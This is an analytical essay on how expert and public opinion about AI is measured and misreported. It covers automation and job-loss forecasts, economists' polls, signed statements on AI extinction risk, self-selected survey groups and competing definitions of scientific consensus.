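*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations without settling on one. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon at work may make full automation seem further away. Respondents may also have considered physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or they may have estimated when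 employers would actually replace workers, despite the instruction.

When researchers named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics, a category that includes their own work. Many American workers are also more confident about their own jobs than about other people's.

This survey could support a headline that AI experts expect machines to outperform humans at everything within a generation, or one that they expect some human jobs to be safe from automation until the next century. Both would be accurate, but they rest on different questions, so each needs to be reported with the question it came from. Neither is a forecast of job losses, because the survey covered what machines could do, not what employers would do with them or how many new jobs would appear. For the same reason, the survey's 2047 date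 is not comparable with the economists' 2050 forecasts.

The gap is also one more sign that many researchers had no settled view of when machines would be able to replace human labour.

### Polls of economists since 2014

In February 2014 the Initiative on Global Markets (2014), a centre at the University of Chicago, asked its panel of well-known American economists whether they agreed that advancing automation "has not historically reduced employment in the United States". Of the 42 who responded, 34 agreed and one disagreed, according to the individual votes in *Robots*, from the Clark Center, which now runs the panel. Nancy Stokey of the University of Chicago commented that if automation reduced employment, almost nobody would still be working after two centuries of it.

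Technologists were much more divided that year, when Pew asked a group of them whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Barker reports in *Pew Report on the Effect of Technology on Jobs* that 48% said yes and 52% said no, and notes that Pew called the exercise a canvassing rather than a scientific survey. The deadline has passed, but the pessimists' answer is still hard to check because nobody counts the jobs that machines destroy and create. Mass unemployment had not arrived by mid-2026, when the American unemployment rate was 4.2%.

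Economists agreed less when the Chicago centre also asked them about the future. In September 2017 it asked its American and European panels whether robots and AI were likely to increase long-term unemployment substantially in advanced countries if job training and labour market institutions stayed as they were. Chicago Booth Review's *If Robots Take Our Jobs, Will They Make It Up to Us?* reports that the Europeans were divided, with nearly a quarter uncertain. *Robots, Artificial Intelligence and the 'Future of Work'* (Potts, 2017) describes the American results as mixed. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, most members of a different European panel thought AI was unlikely to affect employment rates in rich countries over the next decade, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Economy* (Ilzetzki and Jain, 2023).

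The Clark Center's latest poll is from May 2026. Each economist's answer counts in proportion to how confident the economist is in it.

| AI over the next ten years will… | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| substantially increase unemployment rates in advanced countries | 9% | almost two thirds | 25% |
| reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers | 51% | 36% | 13% |

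These figures come from the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026). They don't show that economists dismiss the threat to jobs or expect mass unemployment. Economists are more worried about pay than about job losses, as they were in 2014, when a third of the panel called technology a central reason for stagnant wages.

Unemployment may also be the wrong measure of job loss. Erik Hurst of Chicago and James Stock of Harvard both commented in the 2026 poll that displaced workers are more likely to leave the labour force than to be counted as unemployed. Either could therefore expect heavy job loss and still disagree with the statement. Karger and colleagues asked economists about both unemployment and labour force participation. With rapid AI progress, the economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2050 but a historic fall in participation.

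Whether a poll lets people answer "uncertain" matters just as much. In mid-2026 Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that 52% of the economists it surveyed expected AI to be at least a mild drag on employment over the next year, while 35% expected a net gain and 13% expected no effect. Those answers add up to 100%, so the survey apparently had no "uncertain" option. A "mild drag" is also a much weaker claim than a substantial rise in unemployment. A reader would conclude from Indeed's poll alone that most economists expect AI to reduce employment, or from the Chicago poll alone that hardly any do.

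Economists seem to have become more open to the possibility that AI will cause job losses. The Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026) reports that they used to attribute graduate unemployment to interest rates and to suspect companies of blaming AI for ordinary layoffs. The Chicago polls fit that account only loosely, because the near-unanimous answer in 2014 was about past automation. An economist can be certain that earlier machines didn't reduce employment and still not know whether AI will. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, wrote in a recent Clark Center poll that history isn't necessarily a guide this time.

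### Warnings from company leaders

The heads of AI companies have made much more dramatic predictions. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that within five years AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% and eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Nearly six in ten people in Britain agree with the prediction about entry-level jobs, according to Duffy, Simperl and Cohen (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, though he also expects enormous new wealth. Outside the industry, Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, has said that AI will eliminate jobs and that people should stop ignoring it.

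None of the groups surveyed by Karger and colleagues expects outcomes as severe as Amodei's figures. For 2030, the median economist forecast unemployment of 5% overall and 6% with rapid AI progress. AI specialists were more pessimistic about the long run, forecasting 8% in 2050 with rapid progress. These medians show what a typical forecaster thinks most likely, whereas Amodei was describing what could happen, so an economist can consistently forecast 5% and accept that 10% is possible.

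Economists also expect different jobs to shrink than Amodei does. They forecast that skilled trades and industrial work will fall from 13% of the labour force to 11% by 2050, or to 8% if AI progress is rapid. They expect white-collar work to keep its share of about a fifth in either case. The superforecasters are closer to Amodei, expecting rapid progress to reduce the white-collar share to 16%. The economists' forecasts for individual occupations up to 2030 showed no relationship with a standard measure of how exposed each occupation is to AI. The economists may have been thinking of robots, or of the long decline of factory work.

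Better knowledge of what AI will soon be able to do can't fully explain why company leaders are more alarmed than economists. Even when economists in the survey assumed that AI would outperform every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent by 2030, they forecast 6% unemployment. They disagree with Amodei about how quickly employers would use such systems and where the displaced workers would go, and running an AI company gives nobody special knowledge of either. Amodei and Altman also sell the technology, and a prediction that it will replace millions of workers implies that it works well.

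The economists' forecasts also have a weakness, because they rely on the history of earlier technologies. Electricity took decades to change the economy, but it couldn't do the jobs it created. If AI can do most new jobs as well as most old ones, the usual reason for expecting displaced workers to find other work is much weaker. Amodei's five-year period ends in 2030, the year of the economists' first forecasts, so the unemployment rate will soon provide evidence against at least one side.

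Employment data so far show trouble for young workers but no general collapse. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their 2025 study had found a relative decline of 13%. AI may not be the cause, since Danish researchers found a similar decline that had little to do with whether a worker's own employer had adopted AI. Davis (2026, cited by Karger and colleagues) found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, told a Stanford conference that unemployment was rising more slowly in the most exposed occupations than for everyone else (SIEPR 2026).

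## Why agreement about AI risk is misjudged

People often misjudge how many others share a view of AI risk, even when they start from correct figures. They count the people who signed a statement but not those who refused, they survey groups that formed because their members were worried, and they confuse the probability people assign to a risk with the share of people who believe in it. AI researchers can also be badly wrong about what their own colleagues think.

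### Signed statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* for experts and public figures to sign. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to its preamble, the organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

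The sentence suited that purpose because signers didn't have to give a probability, a date or a remedy. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign it.

A list of signatures also doesn't show what share of researchers agree with a statement. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers sign one. AI Impacts found 20,066 people who had published at six leading venues in a single year, so the signers would make up about 5% of a group that size. The other 95% might disagree, or might never have heard of the statement.

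Pollsters can fill this gap by asking a whole group about the same sentence, and several have done so with the 2023 CAIS statement on AI. Three of the figures below come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, and the 59% figure comes from *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*.

| Group | Agree with the 2023 sentence |
|---|---|
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI extinction, before the talk, March 2026 | 93% |
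| US voters, YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 70% |
| Americans, 2023 | 59% |
| Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | about 40% |

In the poll where 59% agreed, 26% disagreed, and a list of signatures would have left them out. The two Harvard groups are 53 points apart. Two years of AI progress may explain some of that gap, but so may the audience's choice to spend an evening on the subject.

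In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked people to sign its much more demanding *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably. The statement doesn't specify how to measure that consensus. The ban would stay in place if experts were divided on whether superintelligence is safe. Someone could therefore sign because experts don't yet agree that AI won't kill everyone, without believing that it probably will.

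One copy of the page shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists, but also Steve Bannon and Richard Branson, so the total doesn't measure scientific opinion.

The signers also did not all want quite the same thing. The blogger thezvi, who refused to sign a 2023 letter demanding a six-month pause, supports this statement in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Both thezvi and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed it even though they would have worded it differently.

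Refusals are just as hard to interpret. The policy writer Dean Ball opposed the statement, but told its defenders that he would have kept quiet if it had said only that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the condition about proving safety first because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. thezvi notes that others had expected that condition to win over people like Ball, and doubts that Ball would have stayed silent.

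AI companies are the clearest example of how much people's willingness to sign a statement depends on what it asks for. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI as signatories, but none of those companies' leaders. The heads of all three had signed the 2023 sentence. They could still believe it and not support a ban on what their companies are trying to build.

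Nine months later, employees at AI companies signed a different statement, which asked the US government to help prepare a way of slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 people on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google.

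The almost ninetyfold rise in signatures from Anthropic doesn't show that worry there grew as much, because the July statement made a milder request and AI had advanced a great deal in the meantime. The statement also let people sign anonymously, and 267, nearly a quarter, did. Some employees evidently hold views they won't attach their names to, so a list that requires names will miss those employees.

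The signers of the November 2026 statement about Anthropic agree on even less. The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and released it on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and they conclude that the company is "not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signers by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

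The signers include safety researchers, AI ethicists, open-source advocates and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the organiser, Dan Hendrycks, as saying they "disagree on almost everything". Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, signed. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, also signed, as did Thomas Dietterich, the critic who had declined to answer AI Impacts' survey.

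All three could sign because the text is about Anthropic's conduct. A signer can believe the company's warnings and object that it ignores them, or think the warnings are marketing and object that it profits from them. Adding the thousand signatures of 2026 to those on the Center's 2023 sentence, as further votes for taking extinction seriously, would therefore count some people who think the fear is overblown. The 2026 signatures also don't include Dario Amodei, the Anthropic chief executive the signers were criticising, who signed the 2023 sentence.

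### Groups that choose themselves

Surveys of people who share an interest in AI risk have a known number of respondents, but who is in the group can determine the result. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. The table compares the answers of the 59 attendees who agreed to publication with those of the Harvard audience and AI Impacts' respondents.

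| Group | Date | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | 59 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event, before the talk | March 2026 | 89 | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The lowest answer at the summit was 5%. The least worried person there was therefore as worried as the median AI researcher.

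The questions differed. The summit question covered every cause, including nuclear war. Respondents to the Harvard question had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", and they chose from seven ranges instead of writing in a number, so the 50.5% is an average of the ranges' midpoints. But when AI Impacts gave researchers different versions of its own question, the means ranged only from 14% to 19%. Most of the difference between the surveys in the table seems to come from who answered, though wording probably explains a small part and the years between the surveys may explain some more.

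People who think the danger is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, so they were unlikely to be at the summit. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared ideas, circulated essays by prominent members of that circle, and then polled the readers. The organisers accepted that the group leaned towards certain views, but thought many attendees had answered the poll before reading the essays.

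*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, attendees who had heard little about the subject gave much the same estimates of the risk as those who had heard a great deal. This suggests the audience was worried because the event attracted people who were already worried, not because they were well informed.

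The answers also depended on when people were asked. After a 13-minute talk by Soares, who co-wrote the book, then a conversation that included counterarguments and a round of questions, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

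An organiser can thus set the average by choosing whom to invite. If a tenth of an expert panel came from a group like the one at the summit and the rest from a group like AI Impacts' respondents, the average would be about 18% (0.1 × 34 + 0.9 × 16.2). If half came from each, it would be about 25%. The organiser could present either figure in a press release as the view of AI experts.

This doesn't show that the worried groups are wrong. People who study a danger full-time may estimate it better than people who don't. Ordinary AI researchers are also self-selected. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a good reason not to build it, which would lower the average risk estimate in the broad surveys. No group is neutral, so an estimate means little without a description of who gave it.

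A median can hide disagreement even within a self-selected group. At the summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for stopping people from using AI to seize power. The group as a whole leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI itself taking over, although those who expected human-level AI soonest leaned the other way. Reporting that "safety leaders see a 25% chance of extinction" would badly misrepresent one respondent, who put extinction below 10%, thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

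### "Only 5% of researchers"

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Some journalists reported this roughly correctly, writing that most researchers see a 5% chance. Others wrote that only 5% of researchers see a high chance, mistaking the median probability for a share of researchers.

Two groups of 100 researchers could have the same mean estimate of extinction risk but very different views. If everyone in group A puts the chance of extinction at 5%, while in group B five people are certain of it and the other 95 put it at zero, the mean is 5% in both groups. The median, however, is 5% in group A and zero in group B. The survey's median of 5% therefore rules out a split like group B's, which is what a headline about "only 5% of researchers" suggests.

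The share of researchers who see a "high" chance depends on what counts as high. With a threshold of 10%, the share is 47%, more than nine times the 5% in the mistaken headline. The share must fall to 5% at some higher threshold, but the median isn't enough to determine which one.

The first version also needs correcting. Half of the researchers gave 5% or more and half gave 5% or less, so "most researchers see a 5% chance" is true only if it means "at least 5%", and it leaves out permanent disempowerment. A careful headline would be "About half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of extinction or something comparably bad."

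### What researchers think their colleagues believe

A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe. Psychologists have described two common errors in these beliefs. In pluralistic ignorance, many members of a group are mistaken about what the others think. Most often, they underestimate how many people share their own view, according to *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022). The false consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's view.

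In the classic study of pluralistic ignorance, in 1993, the psychologists Prentice and Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. According to the summary in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), students rated themselves as less comfortable than they believed others were. Those who thought their views differed from other students' were less likely to act on them and felt more alienated. Over the following months, men tended to shift their own attitudes towards a norm that students had partly misperceived.

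Either error could affect opinion about AI. A researcher who worries about extinction but never hears a colleague mention it may think she is alone and keep quiet, which then misleads the next worried researcher. Another researcher, whose friends all work on AI safety, may think everyone is worried.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. The researchers said whether they agreed with a series of statements. They then predicted what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. The predictions in the table are averages of the midpoints of the ranges they chose.

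| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| Tests that use only text can measure whether a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |
| Keeping authors anonymous during review is worth restricting early publication | 63% | 51% |
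| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | about 48% |

The first row has the largest prediction error in the survey. Five in six respondents who took a side rejected the idea that scaling would be enough, but the average prediction was that nearly half of the field accepted it. Michael and colleagues suggest that the public discussion of ever-larger models didn't reflect what most researchers thought.

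This looks like pluralistic ignorance, though the survey had selection problems. Only about 5% of the target group took part, 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter, and Americans were heavily overrepresented. But for the predictions to be right, opponents of the idea would have to have been more than four times as likely to reply as supporters, which is hard to believe.

But the predictions don't show that researchers held a definite false belief about their field. In all five rows, the average prediction is between 47% and 51%, whatever the true figure. People who chose among the five ranges at random would average 50%. The predictions about scaling also varied widely, so many respondents may have had no idea. Completely confident respondents were no more accurate, missing by 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident.

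The same problem weakens one of the more reassuring conclusions Michael and colleagues draw, that researchers know the subject of artificial general intelligence and its risks is controversial. In the survey, 58% agreed that understanding it should be a significant priority for the field, and the predictions were split in much the same way. But a group with no idea what its members thought would also have predicted an even split, which would have been close to the actual result.

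Experts did better in a more recent study of "digital minds", meaning computers capable of subjective experience. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked four groups of experts to forecast what share of citizens would believe in such minds ten years after the first one appeared, and then to guess their own group's median forecast. All four groups guessed too low, but by only 3.6 to 8.4 percentage points, and none of the errors was statistically significant. All four errors would fall in the same direction by chance one time in eight. This question is very different from one about extinction risk, but the result shows that experts don't always misjudge each other's views badly.

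### Votes reported as probabilities

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute misreported its own panel's answers to a question about colleagues' opinions. It announced that the average expert on LEAP, its long-running panel, saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panellists had actually estimated what percentage of LEAP members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. The institute had presented a share of people as a probability, the reverse of the press's earlier error.

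titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
- What share of the panel will answer "rapid"?

A careful forecaster would usually give different probabilities for an event happening and for a panel voting that it happened. In titotal's example, an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She also thinks the panel would recognise it 90% of the time if it happened, and would wrongly announce it 20% of the time if it didn't. The chance that "rapid" wins the vote is then 36% (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2).

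The share of votes a forecaster expects for an outcome can differ from the probability she gives it. A pollster can expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Suppose an expert expects 85% of the panel to vote "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to vote that way if it isn't, because people will disagree about what they have seen. If she thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, her best forecast of the "rapid" vote is 35% (0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20). If she instead forecasts that 23% will vote "rapid", she must think rapid progress is only about 5% likely (0.046 × 85 + 0.954 × 20 ≈ 23).

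Probably few panellists did this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what panellists were supposed to estimate. One superforecaster admitted that he had misread it. If most of the others also gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original report was accurate by luck, but nobody can now tell how many did. This makes the estimate of a 4% to 8% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 less reliable, because it combines the panel's forecasts for different speeds of progress and treats the 23% as a probability.

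After the criticism, the institute corrected the wording of its report and explained why it had asked such a roundabout question. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the votes, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. It also trusts the panel as a whole more than any one member. Ezra Karger of the institute gave the example of a stubborn expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens, but can still make useful predictions about what his peers will say.

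These are good reasons to include the question, but not to leave out the simpler one. titotal recommends asking experts first for their own probability and then for a forecast of the vote, which would show what they believe and how far they expect their colleagues to agree. Karger replied that other evidence supported the report's main findings, and titotal accepts that the mistake doesn't undermine the rest of the report.

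### What the public thinks experts believe

No study seems to have measured what the public thinks experts believe about the dangers of AI. In the closest study, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public guessed both groups' views on whether AI could have subjective experience. Each group thought the other was more inclined to expect such AI by a given date. The public's average guesses were 48% for researchers and 44% for the public, while researchers' were 44% for researchers and 53% for the public. Many respondents may have had no real idea, since three of the four medians were exactly 50%.

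Slightly more evidence exists on how people respond to expert opinion on AI risk. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, then estimated again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it.

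The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, worse even than the control, an argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. AI Impacts calls its exercise "small and scrappy". With 500 people and eleven arguments, only about 45 people can have read each one, so the exact ranking may be due to chance.

A reader of the post suggested a good explanation for the result. The argument told participants that experts put a substantial probability on extinction, "e.g. 5%", but the participants' median estimate beforehand was already 11% and their mean was 24%. Most of them therefore learned that experts were less worried than they were, so moving towards the experts' view meant lowering their estimates.

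If that is right, telling the public about the 5% median could reduce concern, even though campaigners usually cite that figure to increase it. Another accurate summary of the same survey, that nearly half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance, might increase concern, because people would see a higher number and learn how many experts share the worry. An experimenter could test this by asking everyone in a much larger sample what they think AI researchers believe, then showing each summary to a random half.

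## When an opinion counts as a consensus

In everyday use, a consensus is agreement on a stated proposition by a large majority of a defined group. Nobody has settled how large the majority must be, and writers on AI use the word loosely. The 2025 proposal for an international agreement on superintelligence based its claim of a "broad consensus" on a result of 38%. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's report on a survey of national security practitioners, uses "strong consensus" for a result of 87%. Philosophers, climate researchers and standards bodies have stricter definitions. Some depend on how many people agree, some on why they agree, and some only on whether anyone still objects.

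### Counting who agrees

In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), the philosopher of science Peter Vickers sets a very strict standard for identifying claims that will last as long as science does. At least 95% of the relevant scientists must be willing to call the claim a scientific fact, and their community must be large, international and diverse. In an article for Durham University, Vickers adds that they must be willing to state the claim without hedging. He argues that no claim that met these conditions has ever been overturned. One of his examples is continental drift, which scientists came to agree on before instruments recorded the continents moving.

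The historical argument is hard to check. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and they were wrong, because bacteria cause many of them. This case is consistent with Vickers's rule if fewer than 95% of those scientists would have called the acid theory an established fact, but that's hard to find out now.

Vickers also designed his threshold to identify facts, so an opinion can fall short of it and still be a consensus in the everyday sense. *How to identify a scientific fact* (Oxford University Press, 2022) explains that a climate report author had asked where "very high confidence" ends and "established fact" begins. An estimate of the chance of extinction could hardly pass such a test, because a researcher who answers 5% is expressing doubt, and few people would call their own guess a fact.

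Climate science is the usual example of a consensus that researchers have measured. In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes classified published studies on climate change and found that 75% supported the view that humans are causing it and none rejected it, according to Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues classified 11,944 summaries of research papers. Of the 4,014 that took a position, 97% agreed that humans are causing global warming. *Consensus on consensus* (2016) compares six independent studies and puts agreement among publishing climate scientists at 90% to 100%.

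The 97% leaves out every paper that took no position. Of all 11,944 papers, only about 33% endorsed human-caused warming (0.97 × 4,014 ÷ 11,944). Cook and colleagues had a good reason to exclude the papers that took no position, since scientists rarely restate what their colleagues take for granted. To check their result, they also surveyed the papers' authors, whose answers again supported 97%.

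Excluding uncertain respondents would badly distort economists' views about AI. In the Clark Center's May 2026 poll, 9% agreed that AI would substantially increase unemployment, 25% disagreed and almost two thirds answered that they were uncertain. Counting only those who agreed or disagreed would raise the share who disagreed to 74% (25 ÷ 34). Someone could then report that three in four economists reject the threat, when most of those polled had said they were uncertain.

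### Asking why people agree

The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that widespread agreement proves little by itself, because people can agree for bad reasons. One of his examples is a 1956 report on atomic radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences. Leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and partly because they thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

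Miller therefore asks whether shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. He thinks it probably is if three conditions hold:

- The people who agree mean the same thing by their terms and use the same standards of evidence.
- Several different kinds of evidence appear to point the same way.
- The people who agree are socially varied, including in who pays them.

Miller shows why the last condition matters by imagining that every kind of study finds passive smoking harmless, but that tobacco companies funded all of them. The evidence would still look varied, but the funding would explain the agreement better than the truth would. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, reports that another philosopher, Jacob Stegenga, thinks rigorous methods for weighing evidence make this condition unnecessary.

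The opinion that AI has at least a 5% chance of causing something as bad as extinction does poorly on the first two conditions. Researchers who answer 5% may be imagining different events, and they have no shared way of turning evidence into a probability. In the 2023 exchange between sceptics and worried experts, the best test that participants could find would have closed only about 5% of the gap between them. Even if a new survey found that 95% of AI researchers held the opinion, Miller would still have little reason to call it knowledge.

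Agreement in a survey may also fall short of a consensus. Miller discusses an argument by Steve Fuller, who calls agreement "accidental" when individuals reach the same belief separately and for their own reasons. Fuller's standard example is a group of people who answer a poll. Pollsters don't check that everyone understands the question in the same way, and a new wording can change how many agree. Most of the evidence about opinion on AI has these problems, including the American majority that expects fewer jobs. The American public is varied, but that doesn't show that 71% of Americans have each weighed the evidence about employment, since many may have read the same news.

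### A text that nobody blocks

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use a definition of consensus that lets committees finish their work: general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The definition, given in Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), also requires an attempt to reconcile conflicting arguments, but it does not require unanimity.

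The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) produces the best-known texts of this kind. Scientists write its reports, and governments then go through each summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on the wording (IPCC, 2024). Every participant can accept the final text, but it may be weaker than what most of them believe.

A process that requires consensus can leave out the possibilities that matter most. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, describe a dispute about the sea-level forecasts in the IPCC's fourth assessment. The climate scientist James Hansen argued that the forecasts were too low because the need for consensus had led the IPCC to discount new, uncertain research on ice sheets. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty more than they needed a consensus. Extinction from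 AI is the same kind of possibility, unlikely by most estimates but disastrous. An international panel on AI that had to agree on every line might well leave it out, and readers couldn't tell from the omission how many of the panel's scientists were worried.

Working groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, don't settle technical questions by vote. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, advises the chair to ask whether anyone can't live with a proposal, and why. If 100 people support a design and five object that it will congest the network, there is no consensus until the group has dealt with the objection. Five supporters can also prevail over 100 opponents if they have answered the opponents' objection and the 100 have nothing to add, as when an engineer who lost the argument recruits colleagues from the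 sales department to post messages of support. People who stop arguing because they are tired don't count as agreeing.

### What happens to the minority

Suppose 95% of a large and varied scientific field accept a claim and 5% reject it. Vickers would count this as a solid consensus, provided the 95% state the claim without hedging. Aviezer Tucker, a philosopher whose work Miller discusses, would say there is no consensus, because he allows no dissent among experts.

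Miller objects that Tucker requires unanimity, which almost never happens. If 100 people each independently have a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is about 0.6%, while the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. He therefore accepts that scientists have a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, although a few deny it. Doctors treat patients on that basis, universities teach it as fact, and the dissenters have almost no influence.

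On a standards committee, the outcome would depend on who the 5% were and whether they kept up their opposition, while in one of Resnick's working groups it would depend on what they said. The IPCC requires lead authors to record scientifically valid views that can't be reconciled with the consensus, according to rules quoted in slides published by ENSSER (2025), a European network of scientists. Participants can also attach formal minority reports to the summaries, though De Pryck and Hulme note that they rarely do.

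Under these accounts, a minority opinion doesn't become the consensus just because the minority is large, worried or eminent. Resnick's comes closest, since a few well-informed people can prevail, but only after they have answered the majority's objections. The researchers who expect a catastrophe haven't answered the sceptics' objections to the sceptics' satisfaction, and the sceptics haven't answered theirs. By Resnick's rule, then, there is no consensus that AI will cause a catastrophe or that it is safe.

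### Proposition, group and share

Anyone who claims a consensus has chosen a proposition, a group, and the share of that group that must agree. Readers often see only one of these choices, and changing any of them can reverse the result.

Even within a single survey, whether there is a consensus can depend on the exact claim. In 2023, 47% of AI researchers surveyed put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI at 10% or more, and at least half put it at 5% or more. The difference was larger in the national security survey, where 87% of respondents thought that AI can infer sensitive information from sources that anyone can read or buy, but only 6% ranked this among the top three threats to national security. Respondents had a "strong consensus" that AI has this capability, without a similar consensus on how much it matters.

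Changing who is asked can change the result just as much. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, compared with 93% of the audience at a Harvard event two years later.

Whether a majority is a consensus depends on the share required. A 70% majority would be enough for many journalists but far too small for Vickers. People can also raise an opinion's share by leaving some answers out of the total, as with the uncertain economists.

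The table applies simple labels to the main opinions about AI, with climate science for comparison. "Near-unanimous" means 90% or more.

| Proposition | Group | Share who agree | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will probably cause an outcome as bad as extinction | AI researchers, 2023 | At most about 10% | Minority |
| AI is likely to cause extinction | US registered voters, 2026 | 27% | Minority |
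| The chance of an outcome as bad as extinction is at least 5% | AI researchers, 2023 | 58% | Majority |
| Existential risk is my foremost worry about AI | AI researchers, 2024 | 3.4% | Minority |
| Safety research deserves more priority | AI researchers, 2023 | 70% | Majority |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | US adults, 2026 | 71% | Majority |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | Adults in 37 countries, 2026 | 46% in the median country | Plurality |
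| AI will lead to fewer jobs | US AI experts, 2024 | 39% | Plurality |
| Humans are causing recent global warming | Publishing climate scientists | 90–100% | Near-unanimous |

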